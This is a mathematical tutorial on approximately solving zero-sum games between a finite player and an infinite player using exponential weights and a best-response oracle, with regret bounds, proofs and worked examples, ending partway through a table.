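# Approximate minimax equilibria with one finite player, one infinite player and a best-response oracle

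## The game, the approximate equilibrium and the oracle

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, each player picks one of three actions, and a table of nine numbers gives the payoffs. Many problems outside recreational games have the same form with a far larger table. A statistician who must choose one of a few procedures and wants to guard against the worst possible state of the world faces a zero-sum game in which the procedures are the statistician's actions and the opponent has a continuum of actions.

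A simple method approximately solves this lopsided case. In each round, the player with the short list of actions adjusts the probabilities it assigns to them, and a search procedure playing the other side responds with the most damaging action it can find. The two sides' average play over all rounds is then close to an equilibrium. The number of rounds needed for a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of the length of the list.

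### Players, payoffs and the value

The finite player has n actions, a₁ to aₙ. The infinite player has a set B of actions, which can be any set, such as an interval or a space of functions. When the finite player plays aᵢ and the infinite player plays b, the finite player loses u(aᵢ,b), a number between 0 and 1, and the infinite player gains the same amount. If losses instead lie between 0 and a known bound M, dividing them by M puts them in this range, and an error of ε after scaling is an error of Mε in the original units.

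Both players may randomise. A mixed strategy for the finite player is a vector of probabilities μ = (μ₁, …, μₙ), and its average payoff against b is

u(μ,b) = μ₁u(a₁,b) + … + μₙu(aₙ,b).

A mixed strategy for the infinite player is a probability distribution ξ over finitely many points of B, and u(μ,ξ) is the average of u(μ,b) over b drawn from ξ.

Suppose the finite player has to announce μ first. The infinite player then looks for the most damaging b and can get as near as it likes to

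f(μ) = sup_b u(μ,b),

where "sup" is the least upper bound, which is the maximum whenever a maximum exists. The best announcement holds the payoff down to the minimum of f(μ) over all μ. Now reverse the order. The infinite player announces ξ, the finite player answers with its cheapest action, and the infinite player receives minᵢ u(aᵢ,ξ). Its best announcements push this up towards the supremum over ξ. Moving second cannot hurt, so the second number is never larger than the first.

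The two numbers are equal. John von Neumann proved this for finite tables in 1928 (recounted in Raghavan's *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games*). The version for a finite list against an arbitrary set goes back to Abraham Wald in 1945, and *On Borel Probability Measures and Noncooperative Game Theory* (Frenk, Kassay and Protassov, 2002) states it with the same finitely supported strategies used here. Wald's theorem requires no continuity and no notion of distance on B. It also shows that the infinite player loses nothing by using only finitely many points, because no strategy of any kind could secure more than the minimum of f.

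The common number is the value of the game, v. The finite player can always achieve v exactly with some μ, since f is a continuous function on a closed and bounded set of probability vectors, but the infinite player may only be able to get arbitrarily close. Holzman (2023), in *The minimax property in infinite two-person win-lose games*, uses "value" in this sense, meaning that each player can guarantee v up to any ε > 0. When both sides are infinite, such a value may not exist, as in the game where each player names a whole number and the larger one wins.

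### The duality gap

Computing v exactly is usually too much to ask, so the aim is a pair (μ,ξ) that is nearly in equilibrium. The duality gap measures how nearly:

gap(μ,ξ) = sup_b u(μ,b) − minᵢ u(aᵢ,ξ).

The first term is the most the infinite player could get against μ, and the second is the least the finite player could get away with paying against ξ. Adding and subtracting u(μ,ξ) splits the gap into two pieces:

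gap(μ,ξ) = [sup_b u(μ,b) − u(μ,ξ)] + [u(μ,ξ) − minᵢ u(aᵢ,ξ)].

The first bracket is what the infinite player would gain by switching from ξ to its best reply to μ. The second is what the finite player would save by switching from μ to its best single action against ξ. Neither can be negative, because u(μ,ξ) is an average of the numbers u(μ,b), so it is at most their supremum, and also an average of the numbers u(aᵢ,ξ), so it is at least their minimum. The gap is the sum of the two brackets, so if it is at most ε, each bracket is too. Neither player can then gain more than ε by switching, so (μ,ξ) is an ε-Nash equilibrium.

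Every pair (μ,ξ) satisfies minᵢ u(aᵢ,ξ) ≤ v ≤ sup_b u(μ,b). If the gap is ε, then v lies in an interval of length ε, and both strategies secure v to within ε. *Epsilon-Minimax and Epsilon-Maximin Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems* (Aradillas Fernández, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) calls such a μ ε-minimax and such a ξ ε-maximin, or "ε-least-favorable".

A pair with duality gap at most ε is an ε-Nash equilibrium, but an ε-Nash equilibrium can have a duality gap as large as 2ε. For example, suppose a₁ always costs 0.5, while a₂ costs 0.6 against b₁ and 0.7 against b₂. The value is 0.5, since the finite player can always choose a₁. At the pair (a₂, b₁), each player could gain only 0.1 by switching, so the pair is a 0.1-Nash equilibrium. But its duality gap is 0.2, and a₂ can cost 0.7, which is 0.2 above the value.

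The distinction matters when comparing papers because *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) defines an ε-approximate equilibrium by what the strategies secure relative to v, while *Online Learning and Solving Infinite Games with an ERM Oracle* (Assos, Attias and colleagues, 2023) defines it by the gains from switching. Assos and colleagues state that an ε-Nash pair secures the value to within ε, but the example shows that the loss can reach 2ε. The slip matters little there because their theorem on games leaves constant factors unspecified. A bound on the gap avoids the question.

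### Why not a linear program?

For a finite table there is a standard exact method. Let B have m elements. The finite player's problem is to choose μ and a number w so as to

minimise w subject to u(μ,b) ≤ w for every b in B,

with the μᵢ non-negative and summing to 1. Everything here is linear in the unknowns, so this is a linear program, and the infinite player's problem is its dual. Raghavan derives the minimax theorem itself from the duality of two such programs. On the estimate of Aradillas Fernández and colleagues, which relies on a recent matrix-multiplication result from OpenAI, the fastest known solver takes time of order (1 + n + m)^2.25.

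The linear program has one constraint for each action b in B of the infinite player, and its dual has one unknown for each. When B is infinite, nobody can write out either program in full. Similar difficulties arise even in finite games. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, objected to the linear program because the table may be unknown or too large for the computation.

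One way to handle the infinite set B is to replace it with a grid. If B is the interval [0,1] and the payoffs change by at most 2 per unit of b, then 101 evenly spaced points put every b within 0.005 of the grid, so moving b to the nearest grid point changes any payoff by at most 0.01. This works well in one dimension, but the same spacing in ten dimensions takes 101¹⁰ points, about 10²⁰. If the payoffs jump, or B has no useful notion of distance, a grid gives no such bound on the error. In one of their examples, Aradillas Fernández and colleagues discretise a two-dimensional parameter set into 50,601 points.

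### What the oracle supplies

The alternative is to leave B unlisted and ask one kind of question about it. A best-response oracle is a procedure that takes a mixed strategy μ and returns an action b with

u(μ,b) ≥ sup_b′ u(μ,b′) − δ.

The number δ is the oracle error, a property of the search procedure. It is separate from ε, the accuracy the user wants for the equilibrium. If some b attains the supremum and the procedure finds it, δ is zero. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues assume this in their main theorem and treat δ > 0 as an extension. If no b attains the supremum, δ must be positive.

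In each round the method calls this oracle once and evaluates the n payoffs u(a₁,b), …, u(aₙ,b) of the returned action b. It uses no other information about the game, such as second-best replies, derivatives with respect to b, or a description of B. Assos and colleagues make the same restriction in their formal model, where algorithms access the action sets only through a best-response oracle and a "value oracle" that evaluates u at a given pair of actions.

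In the linear program, the oracle finds the constraint that μ comes closest to violating, or violates most, without checking every constraint. For any other mixed strategy μ′, the infinite player could still play the same b, so f(μ′) ≥ u(μ′,b), and the n payoffs are enough to compute the right-hand side for every μ′. A single call therefore gives the value of f at μ, up to δ, and a linear lower bound on f everywhere else. In the optimisation terms used by Aradillas Fernández and colleagues, f is convex, the payoff vector is a subgradient of f, and solving the game means minimising f over the probability vectors.

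The floor has an immediate use, because a single call already brackets the value:

minᵢ u(aᵢ,b) ≤ v ≤ u(μ,b) + δ.

The finite player doesn't need its own oracle, because its best reply to any ξ is the action with the smallest of n average payoffs, which can be computed from payoffs already recorded. Computing the duality gap of a candidate pair (μ, ξ) therefore takes one more oracle call, at μ.

The oracle must respond to mixtures of the n actions. A procedure that only finds the worst case for each action separately is weaker, and Game A below shows how much it can miss.

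Freund and Schapire studied this arrangement in finite games before it was used with infinite sets. Their learner repeatedly plays the rows of a finite table and sees, after each round, the loss each row would have incurred. They showed that the learner's average play against a best-responding opponent approximately solves the game. They restricted both players to finitely many choices but remarked that most of their results carry over to infinitely many under mild assumptions. They returned to the subject in *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999). Assos and colleagues call a game with one finite and one infinite player "half-infinite" in an appendix, where they solve it as a subroutine for games that are infinite on both sides. They call the result well known and point to similar constructions in work on robust learning by Feige, Mansour and Schapire (2015) and by Attias,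 Kontorovich and Mansour (2022).

### Game A: one reply is enough

Two games with n = 2 and B = [0,1] are small enough to solve by hand. In the first,

u(a₁,b) = b and u(a₂,b) = 1 − b².

Against a₁ alone the infinite player would choose b = 1, and against a₂ alone b = 0, each for a payoff of 1. Let the finite player put probability p on a₁. Then

u(μ,b) = pb + (1 − p)(1 − b²),

which as a function of b is a parabola opening downwards, with its peak at b = p/(2(1 − p)). The peak lies inside the interval as long as p ≤ 2/3; for larger p the best reply is b = 1 and the payoff is p. Substituting the peak and writing q for 1 − p gives

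f = 5q/4 + 1/(4q) − 1/2.

The derivative vanishes at q² = 1/5, so q = 1/√5 ≈ 0.447, the probability on a₁ is about 0.553, and f = (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618. The range p > 2/3 offers nothing better, since the payoff there is above 2/3. The reply to this μ is b = (√5 − 1)/2, which equals the value. Both actions give the same payoff against b, because b = 1 − b². The infinite player can therefore announce b and guarantee a payoff of about 0.618 whatever the finite player does.

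An exact oracle for this game returns the following replies. The last column is the duality gap when the infinite player plays the returned b alone.

| Probability on a₁ | Reply b | u(a₁,b) | u(a₂,b) | u(μ,b) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.972 | 0.771 | 0.604 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| 0.553 | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0 |
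| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.438 | 0.625 | 0.188 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Near the optimum, changing the finite player's probability slightly barely changes the guarantee but can change the best reply a lot. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 both hold the infinite player to 0.625, within 0.007 of the value, but the best replies to them are 0.5 and 0.75, and neither is close to an optimal strategy for the infinite player. A nearly optimal mix for the finite player is therefore not evidence that the reply on its own is nearly optimal.

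The table also shows what goes wrong if the oracle handles only pure actions. Such an oracle would return only b = 1 and b = 0. If the infinite player had only those two actions, the finite player could mix evenly and limit its expected loss to 1/2, so the value would be 0.5 instead of 0.618.

The oracle error δ limits how far the reply's payoff against μ can fall below the maximum, but it does not directly limit how far the reply is from the exact best response. In this example, when μ gives the two actions equal probability, u(μ,b) = 0.625 − (b − 0.5)²/2. An oracle with δ = 0.01 may therefore return any b between about 0.36 and 0.64, so u(a₂,b) can be anywhere from 0.59 to 0.87.

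The infinite player may be able to secure the value only up to an arbitrarily small margin, as a small change to the game shows. To secure v exactly, ξ must have a mean of at least v, and the mean of b² must be at most 1 − v, which equals v². The mean of a square is never below the square of the mean, and the two are equal only when all the probability is on one point. So the infinite player's only optimal strategy is to play b = v with certainty. Removing this point from B leaves the value at 0.618, because actions arbitrarily close to v remain, but no strategy then secures the value exactly.

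### Game B: the reply must be a mixture

In the second game,

u(a₁,b) = b² and u(a₂,b) = (1 − b)².

If the finite player plays a₁ with probability p, the expected payoff pb² + (1 − p)(1 − b)² is an upward-opening parabola in b, so its maximum over [0,1] is at an endpoint, either 1 − p at b = 0 or p at b = 1. The finite player minimises the larger of these by choosing p = 1/2, so the value of the game is 1/2.

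No single b secures a payoff of 1/2 for the infinite player. The finite player would answer b with the action that gives the smaller of b² and (1 − b)², so the best single choice is b = 1/2, with a payoff of 1/4. Playing b = 0 and b = 1 with probability 1/2 each gives an expected payoff of exactly 1/2 against both of the finite player's actions. No other strategy secures 1/2. Such a strategy must give b² + (1 − b)² an average of at least 1, and this expression is below 1 for b strictly between 0 and 1, so all the probability must be on 0 and 1. The two probabilities must be equal, since otherwise one of the actions would give less than 1/2.

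In Game A the payoffs are concave or linear in b, so the infinite player loses nothing by replacing a mixture with its mean. In this game the payoffs are convex in b, and replacing the even mixture of 0 and 1 with its mean, b = 1/2, lowers the payoff the infinite player can guarantee from 1/2 to 1/4.

If the method starts in Game B with equal probabilities on a₁ and a₂, the finite player already has its optimal strategy. An exact oracle returns either 0 or 1, since both give 1/2. If it returns 1, the recorded payoffs are 1 for a₁ and 0 for a₂, so the finite player could lower the payoff from 1/2 to 0 by switching to a₂, and the duality gap is 1/2. The oracle returns one action per call, so the infinite player's strategy in this equilibrium must be built from several calls.

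## The finite player's update rule

The finite player has to change μ between calls to get different replies from the oracle, as Game B requires, and the size of that change determines whether the method works.

### Why the finite player cannot switch outright

In Game A, the finite player can cycle if it always puts all its probability on the action with the lowest total payoff against the replies so far. Suppose it starts with a₁ and settles ties in favour of a₁. The oracle returns b = 1, which gives a₁ a payoff of 1 and a₂ a payoff of 0, so the finite player switches to a₂. The oracle then returns b = 0, which gives a₂ a payoff of 1 and a₁ a payoff of 0. The totals are now equal, so the finite player returns to a₁ and the cycle repeats. Its payoff is 1 in every round, although either action, played throughout against the same replies, would have averaged only 1/2.

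Averaging over the cycle leaves a duality gap of 0.125, however long the cycle runs. The finite player's average is the even mixture, which limits the infinite player to 0.625. But the oracle has received only pure actions, and its replies of 0 and 1 guarantee that player only 0.5.

Always picking the action with the lowest total loss so far can fail even without ties. A University of Wisconsin lecture, *online learning*, gives a two-action example. The losses are 0.5 and 0 in the first round, and in every later round the action with the lower total so far has loss 1 and the other has loss 0. Over T rounds, a player who always picks the action with the lower total has a total loss of at least T − 1, while the better fixed action has a total loss of at most T/2. Any rule that puts all its probability on one action has the same weakness. If an opponent can predict the choice and gives it loss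 1 and every other action loss 0, the player's total loss is T. The n actions' total losses also add up to T, so at least one of them is at most T/n.

The quantity at stake here is the regret, the finite player's average payoff minus that of its best single action in hindsight:

regret = (1/T) Σₜ u(μₜ,bₜ) − minᵢ (1/T) Σₜ u(aᵢ,bₜ).

Most papers state total regret, without dividing by T. The infinite player can safely best-respond because it sees μₜ before it moves. Assos and colleagues observe that best response has no regret only for the player who moves second. The finite player moves first, so it needs a more cautious update rule.

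### Exponential weights

The rule keeps one positive weight wᵢ for each of the n actions and repeats four steps.

1. Before the first round, set every weight to 1.
2. In round t, play the probabilities μₜ,ᵢ = wᵢ/(w₁ + … + wₙ). In the first round these are all 1/n.
3. Receive the reply bₜ and record the payoffs u(a₁,bₜ), …, u(aₙ,bₜ) of all n actions, including those with little probability.
4. Multiply each wᵢ by exp(−η u(aᵢ,bₜ)) and return to step 2.

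After t rounds the weight of aᵢ is exp(−ηLₜ,ᵢ), where Lₜ,ᵢ is the total payoff of aᵢ so far, so a program only needs to store n running totals. The learning rate η sets how strongly the probabilities respond to these totals. With η = 0 the probabilities never change, and as η grows the rule approaches outright switching, which fails. Freund and Schapire multiply each weight by β raised to the power of the payoff, which is the same rule with β = exp(−η).

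In Game A with η = 0.2, the first reply is b = 0.5, with payoffs 0.5 for a₁ and 0.75 for a₂. The probability on a₁ rises from 0.5 to 0.512, 0.522 and 0.530, and continues towards the optimal 0.553. In Game B the probabilities do not converge. If the oracle breaks the initial tie by returning b = 1, the probability on a₁ falls to 0.450. The next reply is b = 0, which makes the weights equal again, and these two rounds repeat forever. The cycle is narrow, and a smaller η makes it narrower.

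Koehler (2026), in *Playing games with the exponentially weighted forecaster*, uses the example of rock, paper, scissors, where a rule that settled on one action would fail badly against a best-responding opponent. The update rule aims to lose little more than the best fixed action would have lost against the same replies, and it can do so without identifying that action.

### The regret bound and its proof

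For payoffs in [0,1], any learning rate η > 0 and any number of rounds T, exponential weights satisfies

regret ≤ ln n/(ηT) + η/8.

The proof below is from Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's textbook *Prediction, Learning, and Games*. It uses the total weight Wₜ = Σᵢ exp(−ηLₜ,ᵢ), which starts at W₀ = n. If the finite player's cumulative loss is large, the total weight must shrink quickly. But the total weight is always at least the weight of the best action, so the finite player's cumulative loss cannot be much larger than that action's.

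The lower limit comes first. The sum W_T is at least as large as its largest term, which belongs to the action with the smallest total, so

ln(W_T/W₀) ≥ −η minᵢ L_T,ᵢ − ln n.

For the upper limit, consider one round. Each weight shrinks by its own factor, and the total shrinks by the average of those factors under the current probabilities:

Wₜ/Wₜ₋₁ = Σᵢ μₜ,ᵢ exp(−η u(aᵢ,bₜ)).

The right-hand side is the expectation of exp(−ηX), where X is a random variable that equals u(aᵢ,bₜ) with probability μₜ,ᵢ. Its mean is u(μₜ,bₜ), exactly what the finite player pays in this round. Hoeffding's lemma bounds such expectations. If X lies in an interval of length c, then for every real s

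ln E[exp(sX)] ≤ s E[X] + s²c²/8.

Let ψ(s) be the left-hand side. Then ψ(0) = 0 and ψ′(0) = E[X], and ψ″(s) is the variance of X under probabilities reweighted in proportion to exp(sX). Under any probabilities, X stays within c/2 of the interval's midpoint, so its variance is at most c²/4. Integrating this bound on ψ″ twice gives the lemma.

With s = −η and c = 1, the lemma gives

ln(Wₜ/Wₜ₋₁) ≤ −η u(μₜ,bₜ) + η²/8.

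Adding this up over the T rounds makes the left-hand sides collapse to ln(W_T/W₀). Putting the two limits together,

−η minᵢ L_T,ᵢ − ln n ≤ −η Σₜ u(μₜ,bₜ) + η²T/8,

and dividing by ηT and rearranging yields the bound.

The two terms pull η in opposite directions. The first, ln n/(ηT), is the price of starting from ignorance, and it fades as the rounds accumulate. The second, η/8, is the price of reacting to each reply, and more rounds do not reduce it. They are equal at η = √(8 ln n/T), which is also where their sum is smallest:

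regret ≤ √(ln n/(2T)).

With T = 1,000 rounds, the regret is 0.019 for two actions and roughly three times as large, 0.059, for a thousand.

In Game B the regret nearly reaches η/8, so that term is not an artefact of the proof. With η = 0.2 the finite player's loss alternates between 0.5 and 0.5498, an average of 0.5249, while each fixed action has an average loss of 0.5. The regret is therefore 0.0249, just below η/8 = 0.025. Harvey, Liaw and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal anytime regret with two experts*, report that the optimised bound is tight for this rule whenever n is even, and that no other rule has a better bound for large n and T. When n is small, other rules can do somewhat better. For two actions the best achievable regret is about 0.40/√T, compared with 0.59/√T from the formula.

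The bound also improves when the game's value v is low. The same textbook shows that, with a suitable η, the total regret is at most √(2L* ln n) + ln n, where L* is the total payoff of the best action. In a game, that action's average payoff is at most v, because no mixture of replies guarantees more than v. The average regret is therefore at most √(2v ln n/T) + ln n/T. Any known upper limit on v can replace v when setting η. For v = 0.05, a thousand actions and a thousand rounds, the bound is 0.033 instead of 0.059.

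### The bound holds against any opponent

The proof assumes only that the replies' payoffs lie in [0,1]. The replies need not come from a fixed distribution, and B need not be finite. The finite player computes μₜ from earlier rounds, and the inequality for round t holds for any reply bₜ, whatever the opponent knows when choosing it. Freund and Schapire's setting explicitly allows the opponent to choose with knowledge of μₜ. The bound would be useless here if it did not cover this case, because the oracle chooses the reply that is worst for the finite player given μₜ.

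If the finite player samples an action from μₜ, the opponent must not see it before replying. Otherwise the opponent could assign that action a loss of 1 every round. Harvey and colleagues note that such an opponent easily forces regret that does not shrink with T. This issue never arises when solving a game on a computer, because the program uses the averages u(μₜ,bₜ) and does not sample actions.

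### The same rule as mirror descent

Optimisation theory arrives at the same update as a way of minimising the convex function f(μ) = sup_b u(μ,b), with the payoff vector gₜ = (u(a₁,bₜ), …, u(aₙ,bₜ)) of an exact reply as the subgradient at μₜ. An ordinary subgradient method would step from μₜ to μₜ − ηgₜ and then move to the nearest probability vector in Euclidean distance. Mirror descent replaces the Euclidean distance with one that suits the set. For probability vectors the usual choice is the relative entropy,

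D(μ‖μₜ) = Σᵢ μᵢ ln(μᵢ/μₜ,ᵢ),

and the next point is the μ that minimises η(g₁μ₁ + … + gₙμₙ) + D(μ‖μₜ), where gᵢ is the i-th entry of gₜ. The first term rewards moving probability to cheap actions and the second penalises moving far. Setting the derivative with respect to each μᵢ equal to a common constant, because the μᵢ must sum to 1, gives

ηgᵢ + ln(μᵢ/μₜ,ᵢ) + 1 = constant,

so μᵢ is proportional to μₜ,ᵢ exp(−ηgᵢ). That is step 4 followed by step 2.

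The ln n in the regret bound is the largest relative entropy between any probability vector and the uniform starting point. Bubeck's textbook *Convex Optimization* (2014) gives an error of order √(ln n/T) for mirror descent with relative entropy as the distance, against √(n/T) for the ordinary subgradient method. The subgradient bound depends on the Euclidean length of the payoff vector, which can be √n when the entries lie between 0 and 1, while the mirror descent bound depends on the largest entry, which is at most 1. For a thousand actions, n is about 145 times ln n, so, ignoring constant factors, the subgradient bound requires about 145 times as many rounds for the same error.

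The regret also bounds the error in minimising f. Let μ* be an optimal mixture. Since gₜ is a subgradient, f(μₜ) − f(μ*) is at most u(μₜ,bₜ) − u(μ*,bₜ). The average of the right-hand side over the rounds is the finite player's regret against μ*. This is at most its regret against the best single action, since no mixture does better in hindsight than that action. The regret bound also implies that the infinite player's averaged replies are nearly optimal.

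### Where a factor of four comes from

The two derivations describe one algorithm, yet textbooks attach different constants to it. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues allow payoffs in [0,M] and apply the standard mirror-descent theorem, which gives

error ≤ ln n/(ηT) + ηM²/2.

They therefore set η = ε/M² and run 2M² ln n/ε² rounds, rounded up. Hoeffding's lemma with c = M gives a second term of ηM²/8 instead, so setting η = 4ε/M² reduces the number of rounds needed to M² ln n/(2ε²), a quarter as many.

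The mirror-descent theorem uses only the largest absolute value among the entries of gₜ. A bound of M on absolute values allows payoffs anywhere in [−M, M], an interval of length 2M, for which Hoeffding's lemma gives exactly ηM²/2. The actual payoffs lie in half of that interval, and the lemma's bound is proportional to the square of the length, so it falls to ηM²/8.

Subtracting M/2 from all n payoffs in every round removes the difference. This multiplies every weight by the same factor, which cancels when the rule renormalises, so the probabilities stay the same. The regret also stays the same, because the losses of the finite player and of each fixed action all fall by M/2 per round. The shifted payoffs have absolute value at most M/2, so the mirror-descent theorem gives η(M/2)²/2 = ηM²/8.

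Aradillas Fernández and colleagues give a second proof, in the style of the weight argument above, which is loose for a related reason. It bounds exp(−x) by 1 − x + x²/2, so the bound contains the mean square of the payoffs, which can be as large as M², instead of their variance, which Hoeffding's lemma uses and which is at most M²/4. Other treatments accept this looseness to keep the proof short. Seldin's *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) proves the version with η/2 and leaves the sharper one as an exercise. Kale's thesis chapter *The Multiplicative Weights Update method* uses a slightly different update and requires 4 ln n/ε² rounds when payoffs lie in [0,1], eight times as many as Hoeffding's lemma gives.

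In one application, Aradillas Fernández and colleagues choose among three candidate sites for a policy experiment. They calculate that half an hour of computing allows 278,207 rounds and gives an error of at most 0.0063. Their learning rate already guarantees 0.0039, since the first term of the bound is half of 0.0063 and the second is an eighth of 0.0063. Doubling the learning rate would lower the guarantee for the same half hour to 0.0031.

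### When T is not fixed in advance

The best η depends on T, which we can work out from the target accuracy ε if we choose ε before starting. Running the method without fixing T in advance requires another way to set η.

If T is unknown, one option is the doubling trick, which runs the rule for 1 round, then 2, then 4 and so on, restarting each time with fresh weights and an η suited to the period's length. The regret bound grows by a factor of √2 from each period to the next, and summing over periods gives at most √2/(√2 − 1) ≈ 3.41 times the bound for known T. Harvey and colleagues call the restarts wasteful because each one discards the accumulated weights.

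A learning rate that falls over time avoids the restarts. In round t the finite player uses

μₜ,ᵢ proportional to exp(−ηₜ Lₜ₋₁,ᵢ), with ηₜ = 2√(ln n/t).

*Online mirror descent and dual averaging* (2020) combines the mirror-descent analysis with Hoeffding's lemma to prove that the average regret is then at most √(ln n/T) for every T at once. The new ηₜ must apply to the whole running total. Multiplying the old weights by exp(−ηₜu) instead would make early payoffs count for more than late ones, and this guarantee does not cover that rule.

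| How the finite player sets η | Average regret at most | Rounds for the same guarantee, relative to known T |
|---|---|---|
| T known, η = √(8 ln n/T) | √(ln n/(2T)) | 1 |
| Falling rate, ηₜ = 2√(ln n/t) | √(ln n/T) | 2 |
| Doubling trick | 3.41 √(ln n/(2T)) | about 11.7 |

For large n, no rule that works for every T can improve on the falling rate's regret by more than a factor of √2. For two actions, Harvey and colleagues found the exact optimal regret, which is about 0.65/√T, compared with the falling rate's guarantee of 0.83/√T.

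If the payoff range M is also unknown, the two terms of the bound are hard to balance in advance. *Isotuning With Applications To Scale-Free Online Learning* (Orseau and Hutter, 2021) adjusts the rate during the run to keep the two terms equal on the payoffs observed so far. The resulting bound is at most twice that of the best constant rate in hindsight.

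## Why averaged play is an approximate equilibrium

The regret bound only compares the finite player's performance with that of its best single action. A short chain of inequalities combines this bound with the oracle's guarantee to show that the two players' average strategies form an approximate equilibrium.

### The full algorithm

The algorithm takes the list of n actions, a way to evaluate u, a best-response oracle with error δ, and a number of rounds T. It sets η = √(8 ln n/T) and a total Lᵢ = 0 for each action i, then repeats three steps for t = 1, …, T.

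1. Compute μₜ, with μₜ,ᵢ proportional to exp(−ηLᵢ).
2. Call the oracle at μₜ and store the reply bₜ, which satisfies u(μₜ,bₜ) ≥ sup_b u(μₜ,b) − δ.
3. Evaluate u(aᵢ,bₜ) for all n actions and add each payoff to its total Lᵢ.

After round T, the algorithm returns the averaged play. The finite player's strategy is μ̄ = (μ₁ + … + μ_T)/T. The infinite player's strategy, ξ̄, is the uniform distribution over b₁, …, b_T, so a reply played in k rounds gets probability k/T.

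**Theorem.** If all payoffs lie in [0,1], then gap(μ̄,ξ̄) ≤ √(ln n/(2T)) + δ.

### The proof

Begin with the most the infinite player could get against μ̄. Since u(μ,b) is linear in μ, averaging the vectors μₜ averages the payoffs:

sup_b u(μ̄,b) = sup_b (1/T) Σₜ u(μₜ,b).

On the right-hand side a single b has to serve for all T rounds. Allowing a different b in each round can only raise the total:

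sup_b (1/T) Σₜ u(μₜ,b) ≤ (1/T) Σₜ sup_b u(μₜ,b).

The next step is the only one that uses the oracle. Each reply is within δ of the best one against the current μₜ, so

(1/T) Σₜ sup_b u(μₜ,b) ≤ (1/T) Σₜ u(μₜ,bₜ) + δ.

The remaining sum is what the finite player actually paid, and the regret bound limits it:

(1/T) Σₜ u(μₜ,bₜ) ≤ minᵢ (1/T) Σₜ u(aᵢ,bₜ) + √(ln n/(2T)).

This line uses most of the assumptions. Hoeffding's lemma requires payoffs in [0,1], the ln n term requires a finite list of actions, and choosing η requires knowing T in advance. The finite player must also see the payoffs of all n actions after each round. For another update rule with average regret R, R replaces the square root. With the falling learning rate, for example, the term becomes √(ln n/T).

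Finally, ξ̄ gives each round's reply probability 1/T, so

minᵢ (1/T) Σₜ u(aᵢ,bₜ) = minᵢ u(aᵢ,ξ̄).

Chaining the lines and subtracting minᵢ u(aᵢ,ξ̄) gives the theorem. Koehler uses the same chain for finite tables with exact replies, where δ = 0.

The proof uses no structure on B. The payoffs need not vary continuously with b, and the supremum need not be attained. The oracle can break ties in any way and can return different answers for the same μ.

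The average payoff in the middle of the chain also estimates the value of the game, v. The infinite player's best payoff against each μₜ is at least v, so each reply earns at least v − δ. The finite player's best single action loses at most v on average against any set of replies, so the average payoff is at most v + √(ln n/(2T)). *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) uses this argument to compare an opponent that best-responds with one that knows the learner's rule and plans ahead. In a zero-sum game, planning can add at most the learner's regret bound to the total payoff.

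The algorithm records the average payoff and the n totals, so it can also compute the finite player's actual regret without another oracle call. This regret plus δ is a certified upper bound on the duality gap, usually much tighter than the theorem's.

### What replying second gives the infinite player

The infinite player has a regret too. It is what the best single b would have earned on average against μ₁, …, μ_T, minus what the replies did earn:

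sup_b (1/T) Σₜ u(μₜ,b) − (1/T) Σₜ u(μₜ,bₜ).

The proof shows that the infinite player's average regret is at most δ. This player sees μₜ before moving and best-responds up to some error in every round, so no fixed action can outperform it by more than its errors. The bound does not depend on the size of B. If the infinite player instead ran exponential weights over its own actions, its regret bound would contain the logarithm of the number of actions, which is infinite here.

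Adding the two players' regrets cancels the average payoff and leaves

gap(μ̄,ξ̄) = (finite player's regret) + (infinite player's regret).

This identity is exact, and when each player's regret is at most ε, it guarantees only that averaged play is a 2ε-Nash equilibrium. Assos and colleagues state a general lemma that gives ε instead, but 2ε can occur. Suppose the payoffs against b₁, b₂ and b₃ are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6 for a₁, and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 for a₂, where the finite player minimizes the payoff and the infinite player maximizes it. Over two rounds the players choose (a₁,b₁) and then (a₂,b₂), for a payoff of 0.5 each time. The finite player's best single action would have averaged 0.4 and the infinite player's best would have averaged 0.6, so each has a regret of 0.1. But the averaged strategies have a payoff of 0.4, and the infinite player gains 0.2 by switching to b₃. Assos and colleagues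 leave constants unspecified in the results they build on this lemma, so the factor of two does not affect those results.

The infinite player's guarantee depends on replying to μₜ itself. If the finite player uses exponential weights, replying to μₜ₋₁ instead is only slightly worse. One update moves at most η/4 of the probability from some actions to others, so the late reply falls short of the best one by at most δ + η/2, and η shrinks as T grows. But a finite player that best-responds can move all of its probability in one round, and a late reply may then earn almost nothing.

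In Game A, play cycles if both players best-respond to each other's previous move. The infinite player's best response is b = 1 to a₁ and b = 0 to a₂, while the finite player's is a₂ to b = 1 and a₁ to b = 0. Play repeats the sequence (a₁, 1), (a₂, 1), (a₂, 0), (a₁, 0), with payoffs 1, 0, 1, 0. The finite player has no regret, since either of its actions would also have averaged 0.5. The infinite player would have averaged 0.625 by always choosing b = 0.5, so its regret and the duality gap are both 0.125, however long the cycle runs.

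The cycle in the previous section had the same gap, but there the infinite player replied second and had a regret of −0.375, while the finite player's regret was 0.5. One player's regret has to be near zero and the other's has to shrink, and simultaneous best responses guarantee neither.

Fictitious play, in which each player best-responds to the opponent's whole history, is better behaved than best-responding to only the last move. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that it converges in finite games, but the convergence rate her proof guarantees worsens quickly as the number of actions grows.

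### Game A over 100 rounds

For n = 2 and T = 100, the learning rate is √(8 ln 2/100) ≈ 0.235, and with an exact oracle the theorem guarantees a gap of at most 0.059. The reply to a probability p on a₁ is p/(2(1 − p)), so the run is easy to reproduce.

| Round | Probability on a₁ | Reply b, also u(a₁,b) | u(a₂,b) | u(μₜ,bₜ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.6250 |
| 2 | 0.515 | 0.530 | 0.719 | 0.6218 |
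| 3 | 0.526 | 0.554 | 0.693 | 0.6200 |
| 5 | 0.540 | 0.586 | 0.656 | 0.6185 |
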